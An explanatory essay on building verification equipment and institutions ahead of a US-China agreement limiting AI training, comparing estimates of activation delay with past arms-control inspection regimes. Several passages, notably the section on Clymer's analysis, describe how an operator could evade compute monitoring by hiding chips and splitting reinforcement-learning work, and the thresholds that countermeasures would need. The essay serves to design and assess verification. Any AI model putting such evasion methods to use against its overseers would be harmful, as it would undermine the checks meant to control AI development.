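# Preparing verification equipment and institutions before an international AI agreement

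## What an AI agreement would have to check, and why preparation matters

Verification is how one party to an agreement finds out whether another is keeping it. The term comes from arms control, in which states have counted each other's missiles and measured each other's nuclear material for more than fifty years. Like an arms control treaty, an agreement to limit artificial intelligence would need verification because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, do not trust each other, and a state that secretly broke a limit could pull ahead of a rival that kept to it. Although no such agreement exists, companies and researchers have started developing ways to verify one, because many of these take months or years to produce.

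The operator is the party whose data centre or laboratory is under inspection (engineers often call it the prover). The verifier is the party or body that checks compliance, such as a rival government or an international agency. Pre-positioning means developing, making, storing, installing or staffing what verification needs before the agreement that will use it. Activation delay is the time from the political decision to limit AI until the verifier can check compliance to the agreed standard. An estimate of this delay means little without knowing how much certainty the parties want. If both governments wished it, inspectors could enter a known data centre within days of a decision, but without equipment they could establish little about the work going on inside.

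### What an agreement might limit

An agreement might, for example, have to check large training runs. Training produces an AI model by using computers to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, over enormous quantities of data. A rule might forbid runs above a certain size or allow them only under certain conditions. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a Stanford University study, contains two examples. In the first, a developer would need advance approval from an independent safety auditor for any run above a high threshold of computing power. In the second, training would have to stop once the model's skill at cyberattack reached a set level on an objective test. To enforce the approval rule, a verifier must know that a run is happening and how big it is. Enforcing the cyberattack rule also requires a trustworthy test of an unfinished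 model, which is much more intrusive.

An agreement might also limit automated AI research, in which AI systems write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors. It might cap the computing power a laboratory devotes to this work, or restrict which models may do it. Such limits are harder to police than limits on training, because a model can run on the same chips in almost the same way whether it is writing software for a customer or for the next model.

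A cap on total computing power, the bluntest of these limits, would restrict how many AI chips each party could own or operate, whatever the chips are for. The verifier would need to learn less about the operator's business than under the other limits, but the cap would restrict harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

All of these limits depend on chips, because the number of chips limits how much computation an operator can perform. A stock of chips can perform C = N × s × u × t operations, where N is the number of chips, s the peak speed of each, u the share of that speed achieved in practice and t the time. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days. An operator with 29,000 chips could finish in 100 days. The same run would take about two years and nine months on 2,900 hidden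 chips, meaning chips that a party keeps out of its baseline declaration (its first full account of its AI chips and sites). A verifier with a reliable chip count can therefore put a ceiling on what an operator could train in a given period without inspecting its code. The ceiling needs revising as better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability requires, and Baker wants any threshold updated for that reason.

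Chips are physical objects made in a small number of very expensive factories, and large clusters of them sit in buildings with conspicuous power lines and cooling equipment. Model weights and research ideas have none of these properties, and anyone with a copy of the weights can make another. Baker limits his study to training on very large numbers of specialised chips partly because verification looks more feasible there.

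Counting chips does not show what they are doing. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, lists some claims an operator might have to prove: that certain chips only run finished models and do not train new ones, that the model on those chips is a specific one that has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo has a commercial interest in the subject, but its list describes the problem fairly. The evidence for each claim is inside the data centre, alongside model weights and customer data that the operator has good reason to keep from a rival.

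### Records, devices, people and legal powers

The preparations fall into four categories. The first is records of which AI chips exist, who bought them and where they are now. A verifier needs these records to check a baseline declaration without relying only on the declaring party's word. They are hard to reconstruct afterwards, so if a chip changes hands today without a record, somebody may have to search for it later.

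Verification devices include network taps, which copy the traffic on a data-centre cable without disturbing it, and on-chip mechanisms, which are functions built into an AI chip that report or limit how or where the chip is used. The operator must trust that a device leaks no secrets, and the verifier must trust that nobody has tampered with its readings.

The people needed are inspectors, engineers and analysts who understand AI data centres and whom both governments will admit. The legal powers needed are the rights to demand declarations, enter buildings and attach equipment. A government that promises access to a private company's data centre may first have to pass a law, and Baker lists the wish to avoid new legislation as one of the pressures on nuclear arms control negotiators. None of the four can replace another, since an inspector cannot use even tested network taps without the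 right to enter the building.

### The argument for starting before there is a deal

The argument starts from the claim that rivals will not accept, or will not keep for long, a burdensome limit that they cannot check. Baker gives three reasons: when checking is weak, cheating is less risky, each side has more reason to cheat first in case the other does, and nobody is likely to stop the cheating in time. He assumes that the parties will notice the weakness, because experts closely examine systems when the stakes are this high. He also assumes that the parties' incentives resemble either a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, or an assurance game with little trust, in which each side would keep the deal if it were confident that the other would.

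In an assurance game with invented payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, cheating on a restrained rival 3, an open race 2, and restraint while the rival cheats 0. A state expects to do better by keeping the deal only if it thinks the chance that the other will keep it is more than two thirds. If checks catch cheating early enough to raise the payoff for restraint against a cheating rival from 0 to 1, that threshold falls to one half. Good verification also gives each side more reason to expect the other to comply.

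Checking an AI agreement depends on equipment and institutions that are estimated to take months to years to prepare. If all that work starts after the political decision, the parties can either refuse to sign or sign and wait, while AI development continues and nobody can tell whether the limit holds. They could instead sign a quick interim agreement and check it with inspectors and intelligence while they prepare better tools. This would shorten the unchecked period, but it would rely on the kind of partial system that has the worst record in nuclear verification. Inspections designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, as Baker recounts, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite them.

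Early work might be wasted, because there may never be an agreement, or it may include a rule that nobody planned for. Amodo partly concedes this. The firm says that some tools can serve several rules while others are tied to a single claim, and it wants governments and companies to tell it which claims matter most. That seems more a reason to begin with things that almost any agreement would use, such as chip records and rights of access, than a reason to wait. Preparation may also affect whether a deal happens at all. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. It adds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

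### Baker's comparison with nuclear arms control

Baker makes the most developed case that such preparation would be enough. He concludes that substantial preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to levels seen in nuclear arms control, where states adopted verification systems that worked despite similar or greater difficulties. He calls for two preparations. The first is to develop methods for checking AI hardware that protect secrets, resist tampering and have an acceptable cost. The second is to set up an initial, incomplete verification system whose legal powers and precedents would let states close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

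He reaches this conclusion by answering the likely objections in turn. Operators will fear spies, but nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Inspections cost money and interrupt work, but his rough calculations put their direct cost at or below what states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation, provided that the rules cover only computing-intensive development in data centres. Because precedents and legal powers are missing, he would start with a limited system. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. For instance, inspectors from the two superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones.

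The nuclear record behind Baker's conclusion is good but limited. The strongest verification system in each of the three classes of treaty he reviews (non-proliferation, arms limitation and test bans) has had no known major failure, but these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation. His conclusion applies to training on specialised chips, checked through on-chip mechanisms that still needed research when he wrote, and assumes that ordinary commercial chips cannot be used to get round the rules. In 2023 he thought states would tolerate only a lighter verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a low priority, though he expected that difference might shrink. His case largely leaves out automated AI research, which can proceed by running models that are already trained.

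### What governments have agreed so far

None of the public steps of 2026 created a duty to verify anything. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which, by Amodo's account, they asked the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, the United States and China held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition of an incident in the White House's announcement and quoted the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning against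 any drift toward global governance. As US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, which would leave the receiving side dependent on what the sender chose to report.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could give no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent described a more specific understanding, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of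 military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two rivals therefore accepted a limit that they cannot check, but they gave up little by doing so. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent insists that the limit has nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI, which a limit on training or chips would directly affect.

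The next round of the dialogue was due by the end of November, but no public report has surfaced to confirm that it took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary of 24 November, said it was still scheduled for that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th.

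## How long activation is estimated to take

Published estimates of activation delay run from about two weeks to about five years. None is based on measurement, because no government has ever put checks like these into operation across its data centres. Some estimates come from scenarios and others from research reviews or engineering judgement, and they cover different systems.

An essay from 2026 gives the fastest timetable. It imagines a US president alarmed by superintelligence (AI far more capable than all of humanity together). After an emergency meeting, officials reach an interim deal with China in a "scramble" of two to four weeks, and that deal gives them about three more months. The essay takes the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days, as its model. *Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a longer scenario in which Washington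 and Beijing license and monitor nearly all AI chips and so delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group describes it as a recommendation and not a prediction.

The longest estimate comes from academic and policy researchers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre computing "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts verification methods by how much preparation each needs, based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. It is a working paper from RAND, a US research institute, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

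Two further estimates are engineering judgements about particular devices. Clymer spent about a week studying whether governments could restrict training at short notice, for *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, and later changed his answer. Cankaya examined network taps in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026.

| Who and when | What is checked | Standard | Preparation assumed | Time given | How reached |
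|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble timetable, 2026 | Large training runs at a few data centres | Whatever spies, satellites and inspectors can establish | Tools that governments already trust | 2–4 weeks to a first deal, which buys about 3 months | Scenario |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Rules on computing in large and small data centres | High, with state and company secrets protected | Serious investment in monitoring hardware and a jointly checked data centre | "Within a few years"; one comparison assumes five | Analysis under pessimistic assumptions |
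| Baker and colleagues, 2025: human sources | Use of thousands of AI chips for several months | Some assurance, of unclear strength | Little | Available soonest | Literature and 18 interviews |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025: chips and devices | The same | Confidence even against a state determined to cheat | Substantial research, pilots and attack testing | Only after that work | Literature and 18 interviews |
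| Clymer, first view, undated | That declared servers only run finished models | Training slows substantially even if 5% of chips are hidden | About a year of development | About a year, if feasible at all | A week of engineering analysis |
| Clymer, revised view, undated | The same | The same | Work begun at short notice | Feasible; some prototypes within a few months | Further thought and conversations |
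| Cankaya, April 2026 | Data-centre traffic | Looser at the building's boundary, stricter inside it | Secure network taps | Boundary taps most viable; internal taps phased in | Engineering analysis |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Nearly all AI chips, at monitored sites | Each side protected even if the other tries to cheat | Equipment to convert existing data centres | Partly in progress, with more work needed | Scenario |

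These figures start from different moments. Activation delay and the scramble timetable both begin with a political decision. Harack and colleagues count from the start of a serious effort, which could come years before any decision. If that effort took five years and governments had completed four before the decision, the activation delay would be one year. The estimates also end at different points. A signed deal, a working prototype and a system installed in every large data centre could be years apart.

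### What the two-to-four-week timetable would produce

The scramble timetable is so short because it relies on tools that governments already have. The president would ask the leading US companies to sign a voluntary charter setting out what they will not do and how they will check on one another. Meanwhile, negotiators would seek a deal with Beijing that might impose strict conditions on data centres above a certain size, to delay the training of any model capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Spies, satellites and inspectors would check compliance. Officials would probably distrust complicated devices at such a moment, unless security agencies had already deployed and understood them.

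A crash programme during the interim deal would develop better tools. The author counts fewer than 100 people now working seriously on monitoring frontier AI and would not be surprised if that number grew 100- to 1,000-fold, which implies a workforce of up to 10,000 to 100,000.

The estimate of two to four weeks is therefore for reaching a deal, which governments can sign before they can check compliance. The list of questions for the president includes whether China could be hiding large data centres. Until that is answered, the standard amounts to existing intelligence detecting no violations. The three-month figure is even weaker as an estimate of development time, because the same list includes the open question of how much time the United States would need to gain. If the crash programme took longer, the two governments would have to extend the interim deal with the same weak checks.

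A US government might accept those checks for a while. The author guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point at which the United States had stopped, so three months of Chinese cheating would probably not close the gap. China would have no such lead to protect it against American cheating, so it could demand stricter checks than the United States would.

Baker and colleagues give some support to the idea that verification could start quickly. Three of their six methods depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judge that these could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, and that whistleblower programmes need no new or complex technology. An interview programme fails if a cheating state's accomplices can lie without detection, and a whistleblower programme fails if there are few accomplices and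 all are loyal. How much assurance these methods would provide is unclear, because nobody knows in advance which of these conditions the state could meet.

### Why checks based on devices take longer

Harack and colleagues compare what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. Agreements to pool AI resources are already verifiable. Rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after the five years. A system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies also cannot be verified today, and might be verifiable by then. Regulation of AI-enabled weapons would be difficult to verify even after five years. The five years are a fixed point for comparison, so they do not contradict the report's shorter phrase, "within a few years".

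The estimate does not depend on any speculative advance in technology. The time is needed to build and install narrow-purpose monitoring hardware, and to create a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can analyse sensitive records without exposing them. Not all of the report's more than two dozen authors endorsed every claim in it.

The Oxford scheme is also deliberately based on pessimistic assumptions. The first is that an operator can train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers must cover small sites as well as large ones. The others are that algorithms may improve quickly, which would let a cheat do more with fewer chips, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. The scramble timetable contradicts the first assumption, since its author thinks only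 a few data centres could host the dangerous training runs. If that is right, a rule limited to those sites should need far less equipment and less time than the Oxford scheme.

The unfinished work that Baker and colleagues list suggests how the years would be spent. Engineers must design network taps or find suitable existing ones, build small computing clusters that both sides can guard, and make enclosures that reveal tampering. They also need software to check, from the recorded traffic, whether a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed. Companies and governments would then run pilots and pay experts to try to defeat the system. Baker and colleagues expect that, until much of this is done, a determined state would find ways around the chip-based and device-based methods.

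Mechanisms inside the chip have the longest lead time. A 2026 forum post, based on its author's experience and conversations with semiconductor companies, estimates that changing the silicon would take more than two years. Adding a small controller to the circuit board might take a few months, and changing the chip's built-in software might take one to two. Even if Nvidia could start at once, the first chips with verification in the silicon would be those it plans for 2028, and operators would still own millions of older chips.

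### Why Clymer changed his mind

Clymer examined measures that would let an operator keep running finished models but make it impractical to train new ones. The measures would restrict communication between servers, which exchange huge amounts of data during training to update the model's weights but mostly receive and send text when answering users' questions. Clymer judged that, with a year of lead time, governments could securely disconnect the fastest cables between server racks and limit each rack to about 100 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text.

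Clymer's first concern was that these limits would hardly slow training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which need little communication and look much like ordinary use. An operator could therefore generate attempts on the 95% of its chips it had declared and calculate the model's updates on the 5% it had hidden. Clymer considered 5% a realistic amount to hide because intelligence agencies' past estimates of concealed military assets had a median error of about 15%.

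To block this strategy, he wanted at least one of three stricter measures:

- The verifier proves that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the servers' computing or memory, which leaves too little spare capacity for secret attempts.
- The verifier has the servers' memory wiped every few minutes. At 100 kilobytes per second, a cheat would need about eight hours to load even a 3-gigabyte piece of a new model, so it would never finish.
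- The verifier uses recomputation, which means running a sample of recorded work again to see whether the results match. It must be accurate enough that less than 0.01% of a server's output could carry hidden data. Prototypes at the time allowed about 1%, so they needed a hundredfold improvement.

He knew of no demonstration that met any of these thresholds. He thought the measures might take around a year to implement, but called it an open question whether anyone could develop them at short notice.

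He later added a note to the essay saying that, after more thought and conversations, he considered short-notice development feasible and expected someone to prototype some of the measures within a few months. In particular, he thought recomputation and proof of memory, a version of the first measure, would probably work. He cited no new test and did not change the thresholds or the cheating strategy, so the update reflects a change in his judgement of how hard the engineering is.

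He did not mention memory wipes in the note. An early trial gives some reason for caution about them. According to one later reading of its results, a provable wipe of a single rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The plan does not depend on wipes, since any one of the three measures would be enough.

The revision also concerns prototypes, which are far from working systems. In mid-2026, the start-up Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures, and Amodo was building a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. Clymer estimates that Google alone had computing power equal to about 3 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in late 2025, or 30,000 racks at roughly 100 chips per rack.

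Even successfully installed measures might not work for long. Clymer guesses that operators would need at least a year to invent training methods that evade the stricter measures. Governments that had spent a year implementing those measures would then have had two years in total, and might have more robust security features on the chips themselves. If new chips take more than two years, those features would arrive late or only just in time. Clymer also sees no fundamental reason why limits on communication would slow research if AI systems were already inventing algorithms quickly when the agreement began.

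### How standards of proof and secrecy affect the time

These estimates differ mostly because they assume different standards of verification. For a ban on training new models in large data centres, governments could begin within weeks if both accept intelligence reports and inspectors with wide access. If they want physical limits that do not depend on trusting the operator's hardware, Clymer allows a year for disconnected cables and speed caps, though he doubts that those alone would be enough. If they also want to know exactly what work the chips did at both military and commercial sites, without revealing the models, they need something like the system that Harack and colleagues expect within a few years. Governments could adopt all three standards in turn.

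A verifier using network taps could also finish installing them earlier if it only needs to know what enters and leaves a data centre, rather than follow the work from rack to rack. Cankaya finds taps most viable on a data centre's external connections, where traffic is light and the taps would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's cost. Taps on the much heavier internal traffic would probably have to be installed in phases.

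How strict the devices need to be depends partly on how many chips the operator has hidden. Suppose it hides a share h of its chips and monitoring slows training on the rest by a factor S. If hidden and declared chips are equally useful, it keeps a fraction h + (1 − h)/S of its original training capacity. With 5% hidden, increasing the slowdown from twentyfold to a thousandfold cuts the remaining capacity roughly in half, from about 9.8% to 5.1%. With 0.5% hidden, the same increase cuts it from about 5.5% to 0.6%. Years spent perfecting the devices would therefore achieve little until chip records are good enough to rule out a large hidden share.

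AI Futures Project aims for the second situation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, the group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which they would move to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors. The group accepts the missing 1.5% because it calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage, and the deal is supposed to have served its purpose by then. A party that wanted the agreement to last fifty years could not accept the same error.

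The other large difference is whether verification must protect secrets. A reader objected shortly after Clymer published his essay that recomputation seems to require giving one's model weights to an adversary. Clymer agreed that this was "a big downside" and pointed to early research on splitting a model so that the verifier handles only part of it. A state willing to hand over the whole model would not have to wait for that research. In the scramble timetable, governments in a crisis are expected to accept invasive checks of this general kind. Baker and colleagues, like Harack and colleagues, instead start from the requirement that verification protect models, data and code from theft.

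*Plan A* is closer to the open end, with both governments making AI research largely transparent to each other. AI Futures Project also suggests studying a variant with "filtered transparency", which might be easier to agree on politically. The filter would have to be built and tested, so this variant could take longer to activate.

If the estimates assumed the same standards and level of secrecy, the only real difference left would be how much an emergency could shorten the work. The scramble timetable depends on a sudden, large increase in money and staff, and its author also thinks capable AI systems might do part of the research. Harack and colleagues already assume serious effort and still estimate that the work would take years. More engineers could test more designs at once, but they could do less to shorten the time it takes to redesign and manufacture a chip, or to persuade a rival's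 experts that a device is safe to install.

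## How quickly past inspection regimes started work

Delays in arms control are on record because governments have sent weapons inspectors abroad many times, whereas the delays for AI are estimates. The table shows the number of days from a binding decision (a treaty signing or a vote by an international body) to when inspectors started work. This period is shorter than an activation delay because inspectors may work for months or years before they can tell whether a state is complying.

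| Case | What existed before the decision | Decision | Entry into force | Inspectors start work | Days from decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons in Syria | Permanent inspectorate with trained staff | 27 September 2013 | 14 October 2013 | 1 October 2013 | 4 |
| Iraq, 2002 | Commission with 267 trained experts on its roster | 8 November 2002 | On adoption | 27 November 2002 | 19 |
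| Iraq, 1991: nuclear | Permanent nuclear inspectorate | 3 April 1991 | Iraq accepted on 6 April 1991 | 15 May 1991 | 42 |
| Iraq, 1991: chemical | No inspectorate | 3 April 1991 | Iraq accepted on 6 April 1991 | 9 June 1991 | 67 |
| US and Soviet missiles | Small planning group, no inspection agency | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 1 July 1988 | 206 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No inspectorate | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | June 1997 | About 1,600 |
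| Nuclear test-ban treaty | Two decades of work on seismic monitoring | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | No on-site inspections yet | None to count |

### Inspectors who were ready to go

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the permanent body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, made the fastest start. Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack near Damascus nearly led to American air strikes. OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), a decision by its Executive Council on 27 September, required inspections to begin by 1 October and to cover every facility on Syria's list within 30 days. A team of 19 arrived on 1 October. By 22 October the inspectors had visited 37 of the 41 declared facilities, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2013).

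The OPCW already had nearly all the people it needed and brought back only two former staff members. Other governments lent aircraft and armoured vehicles. Syria had agreed to apply the convention provisionally, so inspectors could demand access 13 days before it formally took effect there. Syria had also handed over a list of its weapons and sites on 19 September. The four-day figure therefore leaves out some preparation. The total is 17 days if the count starts on 14 September, when the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for removing the weapons.

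The inspectors found that the 37 facilities matched Syria's declaration. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW completes first round of verification activities in Syria* reported that fighting kept them away from two of the 23 sites where the facilities stood. The larger problem was that the declaration had gaps, which the OPCW found later and spent years trying to resolve.

A UN commission spent almost three years preparing for inspections that Iraq would not allow. The Security Council created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999 to deal with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq did not offer to readmit inspectors until 16 September 2002. UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) shows that by that autumn the commission had 73 professional staff at headquarters, a roster of 267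 trained experts, a database of earlier findings and a supply of commercial satellite images. It had also arranged a logistics base in Cyprus. Its sixth basic training course ended on 8 November, the day the Security Council adopted a resolution giving inspectors stronger powers.

Ten days later an advance team of about 30 people reached Baghdad and began restoring the UN's old offices. The first inspections took place on 27 November, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2002) announced that day. The resolution had allowed 45 days for inspections to begin, and they began in 19. The IAEA, the permanent nuclear inspectorate, handled the nuclear part of the work. By 10 December, 70 inspectors were in the country, according to the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2002).

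Counted from Iraq's offer in September, the delay grows to 72 days. UNMOVIC went on training people and shipping equipment during that time, but even a ready inspectorate cannot start until governments have settled its powers, and diplomats spent much of the period negotiating the resolution that set them.

Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003) recorded in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* that the inspectors made more than 350 site visits in their first two months and found no weapons of mass destruction. The US government did not accept this as evidence that Iraq was complying, and it invaded in March 2003. UNMOVIC had started quickly, but the governments on the Security Council never agreed on how much evidence would be enough, so the activation delay has no end date if it is measured against an agreed standard.

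### Inspectorates built after the decision

The UN had much less to start with eleven years earlier. In a resolution after the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and declare them within 15 days. It left the chemical, biological and missile inspections to a new Special Commission, UNSCOM, whose chairman started work three weeks after the resolution. *UNSCOM*, the United Nations' chronology of the commission's work, dates the resolution to 3 April. The first chemical inspection began on 9 June and the first missile inspection on 30 June. A biological team was at work by 2 August, 121 days after the resolution.

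UNMOVIC's first team of 11 covered all three fields at once. Preparation therefore saved about seven weeks on the first visit and about fifteen weeks on covering every field. These savings are useful but small compared with the three years UNMOVIC spent preparing. Training doesn't explain the whole difference, since UNMOVIC's inspectors also inherited their predecessors' records and premises.

The IAEA's part of the 1991 operation shows that having staff is not enough to start inspections quickly. The agency had employed nuclear inspectors for decades, yet its first inspection under the resolution began only on 15 May. According to the United Nations, an agreement on the rights, privileges and immunities of UNSCOM's personnel had come into force the day before. The timing suggests that legal arrangements delayed the start at least as much as recruitment did.

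Iraq's obstruction then caused far longer delays. The United Nations recorded that in September 1991 Iraq blocked a team that intended to use helicopters and took documents away from nuclear inspectors. In October it rejected the Security Council's plans for long-term monitoring, which it did not accept until November 1993. Iraq had also declared in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons programme. It first admitted to having run an offensive one on 1 July 1995, after UNSCOM had collected what the United Nations calls "irrefutable evidence". A better-prepared UNSCOM might have found that evidence sooner, but Iraq concealed the programme for four years, so arriving seven weeks earlier would have made little difference.

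The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a closer match for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because two rival powers agreed to inspect each other and neither had just lost a war. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States had pressed for on-site inspections for more than 30 years but had little practice at them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, the United States carried out one inspection in 1987 under the Stockholm Document, a 1986 agreement that let states observe one another's large military exercises.

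On 1 December 1987, before the treaty was signed, the White House gave a small military task force its guidelines for designing an inspection body. The Pentagon founded the On-Site Inspection Agency on 26 January 1988, and its first 42 people moved into a vacant office on 8 February. They thought that inspections might begin as early as 1 May, which left less than 90 days to recruit inspectors, buy equipment, open field offices and rehearse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Months, Intense Preparations*. Many of the first recruits had relevant experience. Some officers had commanded units armed with the American missiles that the treaty banned, and others had been military attachés in the Soviet Union or had helped negotiate the treaty. The agency was still seriously understaffed that spring, and staff normally worked 60 to 70 hours a week, according to the Federation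 of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*.

Ratification gave the agency extra time to prepare. The treaty entered into force on 1 June, 176 days after signing, and the negotiators had written in a 30-day wait before the first inspections. The agency had 144 days between the arrival of its first staff and the first inspection, and would have had fewer if ratification had been faster. The 206 days from signing to first inspection therefore do not show how fast it could have started work under pressure.

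On 1 June the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and support equipment, with the coordinates and a diagram of each site. Between 1 July and 29 August, US teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, the Federation of American Scientists reports. The two sides had checked each other's baseline declarations within 265 days of signing and 89 days of entry into force. The activation delay is easier to date here than in the other cases, at least for declared weapons.

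### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty also relied on an X-ray system called CargoScan, which took much longer to start work than the inspectors did. At Votkinsk, a closed city more than 1,000 kilometres inside the Soviet Union, one factory had assembled both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked alike, and both left the factory by rail inside canisters. Up to 30 American inspectors could live at the gate and watch everything that came out. They wanted CargoScan so that they could tell the missiles apart without opening each canister. It would do this by measuring the length and diameter of the missile's second stage.

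The treaty expressly allowed this equipment, but when the On-Site Inspection Agency was founded, the monitoring equipment for the gate was still "in research, development, and acquisition", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors took up their posts in July 1988, and the building that housed their instruments arrived six months later. Engineers had all the CargoScan modules in place by mid-November 1989, but the two governments did not sign the detailed operating procedures until 21 December. The X-ray source was installed in January 1990.

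Soviet officials then objected to how the Americans would store the recordings, to the X-ray safety rules and to the joint operating procedures. On 1 March 1990 the inspectors asked to scan a railcar carrying a missile. The Soviet side refused, and the railcar stood under American guard until 9 March. That day the factory removed it, and two more railcars carrying missiles left unscanned. After a protest at foreign-minister level, experts from both countries spent five days at the site and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns. The Federation of American Scientists reports that CargoScan was working by the end of March. That was 22 months after the treaty entered into force and nearly 28 months after its signing.

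The delay had several causes. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported considerable trouble in building and testing the machine, and its exact operating rules had to be negotiated separately. Some of the delay was avoidable. The Soviet Union chose not to install an imaging system at the American factory it monitored in Utah, and its inspectors were watching traffic from their own data centre by mid-October 1988. Eight months before the crisis, the Los Angeles Times (1989) called American "overkill" in monitoring technology an early lesson of the treaty, though officials thought a later treaty on long-range missiles might need the same equipment.

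The treaty still worked during those 22 months. Inspectors measured railcars by hand and could have some canisters opened, so only part of the checking was missing. A joint trial before the signing could have revealed the disagreements over tape storage and safety rules while no railcars were waiting to leave.

### Preparing while governments ratify

To use the wait for ratification, the states that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that builds a treaty's verification system before the treaty enters into force. The commission drafted inspection procedures, recruited and trained inspectors, and chose their equipment. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, and inspections began that June. The OPCW that reached Damascus in four days grew out of this commission.

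The convention took effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, so the commission's preparation time depended on how quickly national parliaments ratified. The four years between signing and entry into force therefore do not show how long the preparation took. If parliaments had ratified within a year, the OPCW would have opened with fewer trained people and more unfinished procedures, though nobody can say how much weaker its inspections would have been.

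A preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been at work since 1996, but the treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified. The commission has nevertheless built most of a worldwide monitoring system, which Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put at 337 facilities. Its stations monitor for vibrations and sound waves from explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. They detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

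A body can therefore build and run a verification system for decades without a treaty in force, provided that governments keep paying for it and hosting its stations. The system still lacks on-site inspections of suspicious events, which, as Baker notes, the treaty would allow only once it takes effect. That gap would matter more for AI, because most of the evidence of what a chip has computed stays inside the building, while a station in one country can detect vibrations from an underground explosion in another.

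### Technical work before an agreement

The history of nuclear test bans also shows the limits of shared experiments. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not scientific findings, and that inspections also offered chances to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

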